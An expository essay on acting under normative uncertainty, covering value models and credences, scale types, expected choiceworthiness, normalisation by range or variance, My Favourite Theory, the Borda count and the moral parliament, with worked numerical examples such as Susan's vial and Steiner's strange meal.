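# Acting under normative uncertainty: combining competing value models and excluding outlier actions

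## What it means to be unsure which values are right

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what is good, right or worth doing, rather than about matters of fact. A person may know everything relevant about the consequences of her options and still not know which to take, because she is unsure how much the suffering of animals counts, for instance, or whether a promise binds when breaking it would help more people. Most writers focus on morality and use the term moral uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians split over the problem in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to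 the problem in the late twentieth century. Researchers who design artificial agents have since taken it up too, because the people whose values a machine is meant to follow disagree with one another.

### Facts and values

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, distinguish factual from moral uncertainty with the case of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice might wonder whether the nets will arrive or how long they last. These are factual doubts, which a delivery record or a field trial could settle. Even after settling them all, she may not know whether she must give the money away or may eat out, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about bed nets would not resolve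 that doubt.

The same authors think people should have this second kind of doubt more often than they do. Ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people overrate their own certainty. In research the book cites, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. The authors recognise that applying this finding to ethics is an extrapolation, because nobody can check moral beliefs against an answer key.

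### Models, credences and scores

A value model is any specification that scores or ranks actions as better or worse. Examples include utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall; a description of one person's preferences; and a reward function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that a machine has learned from human behaviour. The menu is the set of actions the agent can choose from on one occasion. A model's score for an action is the action's choiceworthiness on that model, which measures how strong the reasons for the action are. A verdict is one model's result for one action, either a score or a place in a ranking. The agent gives each model a credence, a weight between 0 and 1, and the credences sum to 1. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) defines each model *t* as a function from the set of actions to the real numbers,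 where *t*(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of action *a* and *c*(*t*) is the credence in *t*.

In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her at half her healthy level of welfare, which counts as 50. Given to Charlotte instead, it would cure her completely, which counts as 100. If Susan splits the vial, both survive at 49. She is certain that welfare adds up, but she gives equal credence to two models of whose welfare matters.

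| Value model | Credence | All to Anne | Split the vial | All to Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 0.5 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| Chimpanzee and human welfare count equally | 0.5 | 50 | 98 | 100 |

Each row is a model, each column is an available action, and each cell shows how that action rates on that model. Splitting the vial isn't the best action on either model, but it looks like the responsible choice because it is within two points of the best on both, while each alternative is 50 points short of the best on one of them. Susan can therefore conclude that she ought to split the vial while remaining sure that splitting it is, strictly, the wrong act. MacAskill and colleagues infer that "ought" has a second sense here that takes her uncertainty about values into account.

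The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject that inference. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about the principles. Weatherson objects that an agent who is guided by her credence in moral theories cares about rightness as such, which he regards as a kind of fetish, when she should care about the people and animals at stake. Harman worries that moral ignorance would become an excuse.

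The most direct reply comes from another of the book's cases. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but takes the opposite view seriously. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so ordering the foie gras seems a mistake even if animals turn out not to matter. It is hard to explain why without appealing to Jane's credences. As for fetishism, a person can care about both animals and acting rightly. The reply succeeds for Jane, but her case is easy because neither of her models favors the foie gras. Susan's models favor different options, so she needs a rule for trading one off against the other.

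Weatherson has another objection, which is harder to answer. Susan may be as unsure about the rule for combining models as she is about the models themselves, and then about the rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, Andrew Sepielli replies that accounting for more of one's uncertainty may still be better than accounting for less, even if one can never account for all of it. This defence is modest, but it is enough to make the choice of a rule worth debating.

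### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Some arithmetic on the numbers in a table may be meaningless. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates his principle with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so one should use only statistics that remain valid after a switch between them. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same classification to moral theories.

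On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores matters, so any strictly increasing transformation of them represents the model equally well. If Susan's first model were ordinal, its scores of 50, 49 and 0 could equally be 50, 1 and 0. She would know that splitting the vial comes second on both models, but not that it comes a close second, so she would lose her reason for splitting it.

An interval scale adds information about the distances between scores. It permits any change of the form *k* × score + *c*, with *k* above zero, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve the ratios of differences. In Susan's first row, the step from treating only Charlotte to splitting the vial covers 49 of the 50 points between worst and best, and it would still cover 98% of that range after any permitted change. The zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score in the second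 row leaves the differences unchanged, but the cure for Charlotte, which had scored twice as much as the treatment of Anne, now scores only a third more. "Twice as good" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero and permits only multiplication by a positive constant.

Many moral theories do not place actions even on an interval scale. In the encyclopedia's example, Kantian ethics classifies actions as satisfying or violating the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and does not allow for the claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Other theories leave some pairs of actions unranked.

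These limits matter because each rule for combining models needs a particular kind of information. Voting rules can work with rankings alone. An average needs interval scales and a common unit, so that a point on one model is worth as much as a point on another. It does not need a common zero, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores raises every action's average by the same amount. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) attributes to averaging the assumption of ratio scales that are fully comparable across models, which is more than ranking actions by their averages requires. Finding a median requires sorting all the models' scores for an action into a single order, so a 7 on one model must really be higher than a 2 on another, even if the distance between them means nothing.

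### What a set of models can stand for

One of Susan's two models is right about chimpanzees, but she does not know which. Her credence in each is therefore a degree of confidence, much like confidence in a diagnosis, and argument or reflection can change it. MacAskill and colleagues imagine her paying $5 for a letter from her future self that reports the results of long moral reflection, which makes sense only if there is something for her to find out.

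When the models describe a person's wants, there may be no fact about which one is right. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about machines that learn human values, Steiner notes that "I like dancing" fits a picture of his life as a series of activities, while "I like tasting sugar" fits a picture of it as a series of momentary sensations. Both pictures describe him well, and neither has to be the true one. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he suggests that even complete knowledge of a person's brain might leave room for different inferences about what that person wants. He does not prove this, and someone who believes that the brain's state fixes a single set of desires will not accept it. If he is right, a credence has to express how well a model describes the person, partly by that person's own standards for how others should describe them, rather than the probability that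 the model is true. Steiner thinks this changes which rule for combining the models is appropriate.

Models can also represent the values of different people. Szabo and Modgil treat credence mainly as the share of a population that endorses a theory, so an evenly divided public gives each of two theories 0.5, though they note that the same number could express one individual's confidence. The formulas are the same under both readings, but ignoring a theory means something different. A person who ignores a theory in which she has a credence of 0.3 risks acting wrongly, while a public body that ignores a theory with 30% support disregards nearly a third of the people it serves.

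Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, use two terms for this difference. Moral aggregation combines the relevant considerations into one evaluation of an action, and social aggregation combines the judgments of different people. In a table like Susan's, moral aggregation fills in a cell, and social aggregation combines the cells in a column. Their example is a moderation system that must either remove or keep a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a historic image of war that shows a naked child. One consideration favours removal (protecting children) and one counts against it (losing a historical document). Two considerations favour keeping the photograph (its historical importance and its place in the public domain) and one counts against it. If the designer counts favourable considerations, keeping wins by two to one. If a single unfavourable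 consideration is enough to rule out an option, neither option is permissible. The designer has to choose between such rules before consulting anybody else.

Some developers hope to avoid these choices by asking the public and combining the answers. Baum and Slavkovik object that this only moves the moral decision elsewhere, since somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh each person's input, and which procedure to use. Pooling answers can also be the wrong approach. A phone that filters images for an owner who objects to nudity should arguably follow that owner, not the average citizen. Baum and Slavkovik argue convincingly that polling is not neutral, but they do not reject it or settle whether it is better or worse than the alternatives. For an agent unsure of both the facts and the values, they define a separate operation, uncertainty aggregation,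 which weights the score for each pairing of a possible situation and a value model by the pairing's probability, then adds the results.

### Ten models and a strange meal

An example from Steiner shows how much can depend on the rule. You want to predict the best possible meal, and you have ten models of your own tastes. Nine of them rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Steiner says you would probably be tempted to try it. He mentions no other dish, so for comparison we can add an ordinary meal that all ten models rate 7, and give each model a credence of 0.1.

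| | Strange meal | Ordinary meal (added to Steiner's example) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine models | 2 | 7 |
| Tenth model | 1,000 | 7 |
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 |
| Median | 2 | 7 |

The strange meal's mean is (9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8, so an agent that averages will order it. An agent that goes by the median will order the ordinary meal, given the same models, credences and menu. Any tenth rating above 52 would still have given the strange meal the higher mean. This is an instance of what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a model with little credence determines the choice because its scores are very large.

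The scale of the ratings also matters. Suppose that the ratings are comparable in level but that the distances between them carry no information. One may then replace every rating with its base-10 logarithm. The mean becomes about 0.57 for the strange meal and 0.85 for the ordinary meal, which reverses the recommendation, while the medians keep their order. The strange meal has the higher mean only if the step from 2 to the tenth model's rating is more than ten times the step from 2 to 7. That ratio is about 200 with the original ratings and about 5 with the logarithms. How to interpret the 1,000 depends on what the models represent. It could reflect a fact about your taste that the other nine models leave out, an error in a model that is unreliable for unfamiliar food, or, if the ten models represent ten diners, one diner's strong liking for the meal.

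Before ordering, the agent has to decide how to combine the ten models, whether by an average, a median, a vote or some kind of bargain. It also has to decide whether to exclude the strange meal for being strange, whatever its score. If it judges a rating of 1,000 too extreme to use, it has to decide whether to discard only that rating or the whole tenth model, including its unremarkable 7 for the ordinary meal.

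## Averaging the models' scores, and finding a common scale

The most widely discussed rule for combining value models treats them as a careful gambler treats possible outcomes. The agent multiplies each model's score for an action by her credence in that model, then adds the products. In Szabo and Modgil's notation, with *c*(*t*) for the credence and *t*(*a*) for the score, the expected choiceworthiness of action *a* is

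EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*),

with the sum running over all the models. The rule recommends whichever action on the menu has the highest total.

Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, has a credence of 0.5 in each of her models. Giving the whole vial to Anne has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, giving it to Charlotte has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, and splitting it has 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, so she should split it. Splitting remains the best option as long as her credence in the human-only model is between about 4% and 98%.

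### The parallel with factual uncertainty

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule by comparing uncertainty about values with uncertainty about facts. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty, an agent should maximise a probability-weighted average whether she is unsure about biology or tomorrow's weather. MacAskill and Ord argue that changing the formula only for moral propositions would be arbitrary unless something sets those propositions apart.

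Moral truths may be necessary, but we can still reasonably assign them probabilities. It sounds odd to speak of a 30% chance that utilitarianism is true, because if it is true, it could not have been false. The same is true of mathematics. Suppose somebody offers you $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been different, but if you have never worked it out, it is reasonable to have a credence of 0.1 and to pay up to $1 for the bet.

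Their other argument concerns a diner who is certain that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual (about what chickens can experience) or moral (about which experiences make something a person). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

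These arguments support treating uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, which does not necessarily mean averaging. MacAskill and Ord accept this. If the right theory for factual risks gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's does, they would use it for values too. One enormous score can outweigh all the others in an average, but they regard this as a problem for decision theory in general, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven has the same effect.

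The parallel with an ordinary gamble is weakest where the scores need a common unit, a problem MacAskill and Ord acknowledge. In an ordinary gamble, a single value model scores every outcome, so all the scores share a unit. An agent who is unsure about values has a separate set of scores from each model, and these may not share a unit. MacAskill and Ord therefore defend the rule only where scores are comparable. Susan's scores are comparable because her models agree about the value of Anne's welfare and differ only about whether Charlotte's counts.

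### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

Two simpler rules avoid comparing scores between models. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the model in which she has the most credence. Under My Favourite Option, she chooses the action most likely to be right, where an action's probability of being right is the total credence of the models that rank it first.

Both rules ignore the stakes. Suppose you have a credence of 0.51 in a model on which one action is right and the alternative slightly wrong, and 0.49 in a model on which the first action is gravely wrong and the alternative right. Both rules select the first action. Neither would select splitting the vial in Susan's case, since none of her models ranks splitting first.

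My Favourite Theory also depends on how one counts theories. In a case from MacAskill and Ord, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory is deciding whether to kill one person to save ten. Utilitarianism is her favourite, so under My Favourite Theory she must kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The rival is now her favourite, so she must refrain, even though the two versions of utilitarianism agree about this case.

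Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of an agent who is almost sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She does not know exactly how much more, so she divides her credence among 98 versions of the view, with 0.01 in each, and has the remaining 0.02 in utilitarianism. The proposal counts these versions as separate theories, which makes utilitarianism her favourite, and she must follow it even when the act it requires is wrong under all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

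Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this objection needs an unstated premise. If the 98 versions obviously belong together, there is a natural way to group theories, and proponents of My Favourite Theory can use it. If the objection is instead that the act is probably wrong, it relies on My Favourite Option, which has a serious fault.

MacAskill and Ord show that fault with three models of almost equal credence and four options. From best to worst, the first model ranks them A, A′, C, B; the second C, B, A, A′; and the third B, A, A′, C. An agent who holds A and follows My Favourite Option exchanges it for B, because the second and third models prefer B. She then exchanges B for C, which the first and second models prefer, and C for A′, which the first and third prefer. She ends up with A′, which all three models rank below A. Someone could repeat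 the process and leave her steadily worse off.

### Whether moral doubt should affect the choice at all

Brian Hedden also denies that Susan's credences in moral theories bear on what she ought to do, and his argument in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016) is more detailed than the complaint about fetishism. He starts with a person who gives a friend with a headache some pills that, unknown to anybody, are rat poison. She ought not to do this in one sense, but she ought to in another sense, which is relative to her beliefs. Hedden recognises the second sense because she had no access to the relevant fact, she needed guidance that she could use, and nobody would blame her.

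Hedden doubts that any of these reasons extends to moral ignorance. Fundamental moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, which would make them accessible in principle to everyone. An agent who wants guidance has ordinary reasons to think harder, and these do not require a theory of hedging. On blame, he cites Elizabeth Harman's example of protesters who shout at women outside abortion clinics. Harman holds that if the protesters' views are false, they are to blame for the distress they cause, even if they reached those views responsibly. Hedden adds that a person can be excused for an act without there being any sense in which he ought to have done it, as when a brutal childhood may excuse a man's violence.

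The argument about access would also rule out betting on the thousandth digit of π according to one's credence, which is sensible even though anyone can in principle work out the digit by reflection alone. The argument about blame does not count against MacAskill and Ord's position, because they describe what a rational and conscientious person would choose and leave open whether ignorance excuses. On guidance, Hedden is right that Susan has reason to keep thinking, but in the case as described she must act now, and she cannot work out what to do with the vial from "do what is right".

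Brian Weatherson tests hedging in a case with no moral stakes. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He won't enjoy the art, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that contact with beauty makes a life go better. Weatherson thinks that Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even if he would lose nothing by visiting. MacAskill and Ord answer that he would lose something, because he would spend a dull hour there. They change the case so that Bob chooses between two equally long routes, and find it plausible that he should take the one that passes fine buildings. They also describe Rebecca, who is evenly split between thinking that a good life consists of pleasure and thinking that it consists of self-realisation. She can have nearly all of both by giving up one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. This compromise looks like ordinary concern for her own life, so it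 is hard to claim that all hedging is fetishistic.

Hedden presents his case as tentative, and these replies answer most of it. His other objection, that nothing determines how different models' scores compare, is harder to answer.

### Why scores from different models may share no unit

An interval scale permits multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000, but doing so would give that model a thousand times its previous weight in an average. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts the problem of comparing values across theories among the three most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt.

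Hedden illustrates the problem of finding a common scale with two views about population. The total view ranks worlds by their total happiness, and the average view ranks them by their average happiness. An agent can raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness from *x* to *x*/2. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion *x*, while the average would fall by *x*/2. If she uses these numbers as scores, she must expand the population unless her credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion.

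She could multiply the average view's scores by some large number to compensate. The average view would then dominate for small increases in population, but the total view would still dominate for large enough ones. Her choice of multiplier would set the size of increase at which the total view starts to dominate, and neither view provides a basis for choosing that size.

She could try to calibrate the two views on outcomes where they agree, but the resulting scale depends on which outcomes she picks. Total and average happiness are the same in a world with one person, so she could give such worlds equal scores on both views. If a one-person world at happiness 10 then scores 10 on both, a two-person world where each person's happiness is 10 scores 10 on the average view and 20 on the total view. But the views also agree about the relative merits of worlds with two equally happy people. If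 she calibrated on those worlds instead, the two views would give different scores to one-person worlds. Andrew Sepielli once proposed this kind of calibration and later disavowed it.

The difficulty doesn't always arise. MacAskill and Ord point out that it clearly makes sense to say that giving to Oxfam matters more on Peter Singer's view of famine relief than on common-sense morality, because the two views agree about nearly everything else. Susan's case is similar. Views that have little in common are harder to compare. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, contrasts a view on which only happiness has value with one on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither view includes an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, so averaging their scores looks like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

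Carr also considers models that only rank actions, but she doubts that anyone should take a purely ordinal morality seriously. Such a view could rank donating $5,000 above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not represent the bombing as much worse than either. She suspects that many apparently ordinal views really contain some rough information about how much better one action is than another, and she represents each of them by a set of scoring functions instead of a single one. When the set is very wide, however, the decision rule may forbid almost nothing.

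### Normalisation by range, by mean to maximum, and by variance

If the models have no common unit, an agent can impose one. Each normalisation method rescales the models' scores so that a chosen statistic, such as their spread, is the same for every model. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, the distance from the worst action's score to the best's. Sepielli argued that this was arbitrary and asked why one should not instead equalise the distance from the mean score to the maximum. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour equalising the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. To do this, an agent divides each model's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

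An invented example shows that the scaling method can determine which action is chosen. Two models, each with a credence of 0.5, score five actions. The three columns on the right show each action's average score after dividing each model's scores by their range, by the distance from their mean to their maximum, or by their standard deviation.

| Action | First model | Second model | Range | Mean to maximum | Variance |
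|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50 | 0.80 | **2.08** | 2.16 |
| B | 4 | 43 | 0.83 | 2.06 | **2.20** |
| C | 5 | 34 | **0.84** | 1.99 | 2.19 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each method sets an exchange rate between the two models' points. Normalising by range (5 and 50) makes a point on the first model worth 10 on the second. Normalising by the distance from mean to maximum (2.6 and 16.6) gives a rate of about 6.4, and normalising by standard deviation (about 2.06 and 17.5) gives about 8.5. Moving from A to B gains one point on the first model and loses seven on the second. Moving from B to C gains another point and loses nine. With the same models and credences, neither move is worthwhile at a rate of 6.4, only the first is at 8.5, and both are at 10.

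MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the distance from mean to maximum because it treats a model differently when its scores are reversed. Suppose one model scores nine actions at 10 and a tenth at 0, while another scores nine at 0 and a tenth at 10. The distance is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, so equalizing the distances makes a point on the first worth nine points on the second. It is hard to see why a model with one terrible action should have so much more influence than a model with one excellent action.

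They object that the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. They imagine an agent with a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 0.01 in an absolutist view on which every action is either permitted or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. Giving both views the same range makes a lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Normalising by variance reduces the absolutist view's influence, because its scores are all at the two ends of its scale while most utilitarian scores are near the middle.

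### Equal say, and what the argument for variance assumes

Examples like these can rule out one method without justifying another. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore start from a principle of equal say, which holds that models with equal credence should have equal influence on what the agent does. They make this precise in two ways.

The first is geometric. For two actions, plot each model as a point, with its score for one action on the horizontal axis and its score for the other on the vertical. A model that scores both actions equally lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice. The further a model lies from the diagonal, the more influence it has. A model with scores of 4 and 1 is about 2.1 away, and a model with scores of 3 and 4 is only about 0.7 away. To give them equal influence, one would shrink the first model's scores or stretch the second's until the distances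 matched. The same construction works for any finite number of actions. A model's distance from the nearest point where all actions score equally is then proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equal distances mean equal variances.

This result depends on measuring distance in a straight line, as in Pythagoras's theorem. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences, equal say requires equalising the average distance from the median score. If it is only the largest difference, equal say requires equalising the range, which the paper has already rejected on other grounds. The paper concedes that straight-line distance is not obviously right, but considers it the most natural measure because it treats all directions alike.

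The second argument uses the idea of voting power. It starts from near-total ignorance about how the agent will divide her credence among the models, then adds a little credence to one of them. One option is to make this addition equally likely to change the chosen action whichever model receives it. That means equalising the average gap between pairs of scores, which is another normalisation method. But some changes of action raise the model's score more than others. The argument therefore weights each change by the gain in score, measured on the normalised scale. Variance normalisation is then the only method that gives every model the same expected gain.

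The proof assumes that the ignorance is symmetric between actions and that whether one action appears on a menu is independent of which others appear. Real menus often violate the second assumption, since a hospital that offers one treatment for a disease usually offers its alternatives too. Both arguments lead to variance in what the authors regard as their most natural versions. They claim only that this is a reason to prefer variance to other statistical methods.

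The authors record the objection that models need not have equal influence, because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a model implies that little is at stake, inflating its scores misrepresents it. This objection has force when credences measure confidence in what is true, but much less when each model represents a group of citizens, who have a claim to be heard equally.

Calculating the variance also requires choosing which actions to include. A narrow method includes only the actions on the current menu. This is easy to apply, but it makes every decision equally important on every model, so telling a lie could not matter more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. It also makes a model's scale depend on the menu, so removing an action can change the choice among the rest. Every narrow method can therefore produce cycles. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in a model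 that ranks three actions C, B, A from best to worst, and 0.3 in each of two models that rank them A, C, B and B, A, C. When a menu has only two actions, every narrow method gives each model the same gap between them, so the agent chooses the action preferred by the models with more total credence. She chooses B over A, C over B and A over C.

A broad method uses all the actions that the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely she thought each was before she had any evidence. Her scale then stays the same from one choice to the next, which prevents the cycles. But hardly anyone could state such a distribution, let alone calculate a variance from it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct and leave open how people should make one.

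### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but now argues against it without comparing scores across models. The argument begins with an agent who is evenly divided between two models. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. After reading it, she will have a credence of, say, 0.6 in the model it supports. She will then choose between a safe action, which scores 4 on both models, and a risky one, which scores 5 on the newly favoured model and 1 on the other.

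Under My Favourite Theory, she takes the risky action whichever model the paper supports. If the first model is true, the paper has a 0.6 probability of supporting it, so this plan's expected score on that model is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on the second model. Always playing safe has an expected score of 4 on both. So before she reads the paper, she can be certain that her plan has a lower expected score than always playing safe, whichever model is true.

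The same problem affects My Favourite Option and the Borda rule, a voting method that scores actions by their rank. It also affects range and variance normalisation when they use only the current menu. With two actions and two opposed models, all of these rules follow the model with more credence.

Oddly, the stakes in this story depend on the news. Gustafsson removes this dependence in a longer version, in which a separate random event determines which of two menus the agent faces. With the same shift in credence, following the favoured model has an expected score of 5.3 on both models, compared with 6 for always playing safe.

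Averaging with a fixed exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, prevents the agent from adopting a plan that is worse on every model. Suppose one point on the second model is worth *k* points on the first. When the paper supports the first model, the risky action gains one point on that model and loses three on the second, so it has the higher average only if 0.6 > 0.4 × 3*k*, which requires *k* to be below 0.5. When the paper supports the second model, the risky action has the higher average only if *k* is above 2. No rate satisfies both conditions, so the agent never plans to take the risky action in both cases.

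The argument has limits. She makes only one of the two choices, and if the paper supports the true model, the risky action does turn out better. The loss is in the plan's expected score before the news arrives, so someone who thinks only the present choice matters may not be persuaded. But an agent that will face many such choices should expect the losses to add up.

A defender of the rules could instead say that she should adopt the best plan at the start and keep to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring moral evidence she has gained since, and that nothing gives the starting point such authority. Alternatively, she could normalise over every action in the decision tree, but then options she can no longer reach would affect what she should do now.

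Broad normalisation with a fixed weighting avoids the trap because it amounts to a fixed exchange rate. Gustafsson has a separate objection to this approach, which is that what is conscientious today should not depend on what the agent happened to believe before she had any evidence. This is a reasonable worry about where the rate comes from, but it does not show that the rule leads to worse plans.

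Gustafsson concludes that averaging may be the best available rule even though its exchange rates are arbitrary. He rejects MacAskill's attempt to ground them, the suggestion that choiceworthiness is an absolute quantity, like electric charge, on a single scale shared by all moral theories. If so, two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every comparison even though everything matters twice as much on one of them. No argument for utilitarianism favours either version, so the agent would have to divide her credence between them arbitrarily, which would make her averages arbitrary too.

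### Values without theories, and suppositional desires

Carr's 2020 paper "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" tries to avoid comparisons between theories by giving the agent credences in how good or bad each action is. She asks how bad this lie might be, rather than how probable utilitarianism is and how bad lying is if it is true. As Carr later restates it, the expected value of an action *a* is the sum of *cr*(*u*(*a*) = λ) × λ over the possible values λ, where *cr* is the agent's credence and *u* is the true moral scoring, whatever it is. She defines the possible values of the available actions relative to one another.

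Suppose someone measures wrongs in units of one broken lunch appointment. She has a credence of 0.7 that eating chicken is not wrong at all, 0.2 that it is as bad as one broken appointment, and 0.1 that it is as bad as ten. The expected wrong is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2 appointments. The calculation doesn't refer to any theory, so she needs no exchange rate between theories.

She does need a reason for the ten. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, argues that Carr's method neither avoids nor helps to solve the problem of justifying comparisons, because the problem isn't specific to theories. He still thinks her method is usable. His criticism seems right for the hard cases. Someone torn between total and average happiness can say how likely she thinks it is that halving the average would be a grave wrong, but to say how grave, she must still weigh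 it against a reduction in the total. The method is more helpful for people whose doubts never took the form of complete theories, which probably includes most people.

The philosopher Nicholas Makins takes the scores from the agent's own desires. For each model, the agent supposes that it is true and asks how strongly she would then want each action. The model specifies what would matter, and her own attitudes determine how strong the desire would be. Since all the desires are hers, she can compare them as she compares her other desires, so she can calculate the average even if a model only ranks actions.

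An agent who uses this method no longer averages what the models themselves imply about the stakes. Someone who would care little about chickens even if she assumed that their suffering matters greatly will give that assumption little weight, however high her credence in it. Two people with identical credences may therefore reach different decisions. That is acceptable if the aim is a choice that makes sense by the agent's own standards, but a serious drawback if the aim is to guard against her failing to care about the right things.

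## Voting and bargaining between models

Averaging models requires scores on a common scale, but some models only rank actions, and others give scores in units that can't be compared. An agent with such models is like a committee whose members disagree, so philosophers have borrowed two methods that committees use, voting and negotiation.

### The Borda count

William MacAskill recommends the Borda count for models that only rank actions. Under each model, an action earns one point for every action ranked below it. The agent multiplies an action's points under each model by her credence in that model, adds the results, and takes the action with the highest total.

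Suppose a donor can give to a clinic or to an animal shelter. She has a credence of 0.6 in a model that ranks the clinic first and 0.4 in one that ranks the shelter first. The clinic scores 0.6 and the shelter 0.4, so she gives to the clinic. Then a second shelter, which does the same work slightly less well, asks for the money, and both models rank it just below the first.

| | Credence | Clinic | First shelter | Second shelter |
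|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model favouring people | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model favouring animals | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda total | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The first shelter now wins. Nobody would choose the second shelter, but adding it puts the clinic two places behind the first shelter on one model, while the clinic still leads by only one place on the other. The Borda count gives every one-place difference in rank the same weight, so whoever lists the options can influence the result by including variants of one of them. The donor could count near-duplicates as a single action, but she would then have to decide how similar two actions must be, much as My Favourite Theory requires her to decide when two theories are the same.

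Some defect of this kind is hard to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) discusses a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about two attractive conditions. Unanimity requires that if every model ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an action does not change the choice between the existing ones. With three or more actions, a deterministic rule can satisfy both conditions only if a single model always decides. The Borda count satisfies unanimity but violates independence.

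### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an agent could imagine a parliament of moral theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, and may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

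The lottery gives a majority a reason to negotiate. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, one model scores three actions at 100, 99 and 0, and another at 0, 99 and 100. Suppose the first model has 60 delegates and the second has 40. Under majority voting, the 60 can secure a score of 100 on their model, so they have no reason to negotiate. Under the lottery, if both sides vote for their favourites, the expected scores are 60 on the first model and 40 on the second. Both sides do better by agreeing on the middle action, which scores 99 on each. Without negotiation, the lottery would select the favourite action of a randomly drawn model, so the middle action could never win.

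A lottery can also select something that almost every delegate strongly opposes. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a model with a credence of 0.001 that favours shutting down the entire internet permanently, which two other models regard as a disaster. The other delegates have nothing to offer its supporters in a bargain, because that model scores all the remaining actions equally. An agent that held a new lottery for each of 1,000 decisions would have about a 63% chance of shutting the internet down. Newberry and Ord's remedy is to deceive the delegates, who negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would notice the deception, but the agent can stipulate what its delegates believe because they are imaginary.

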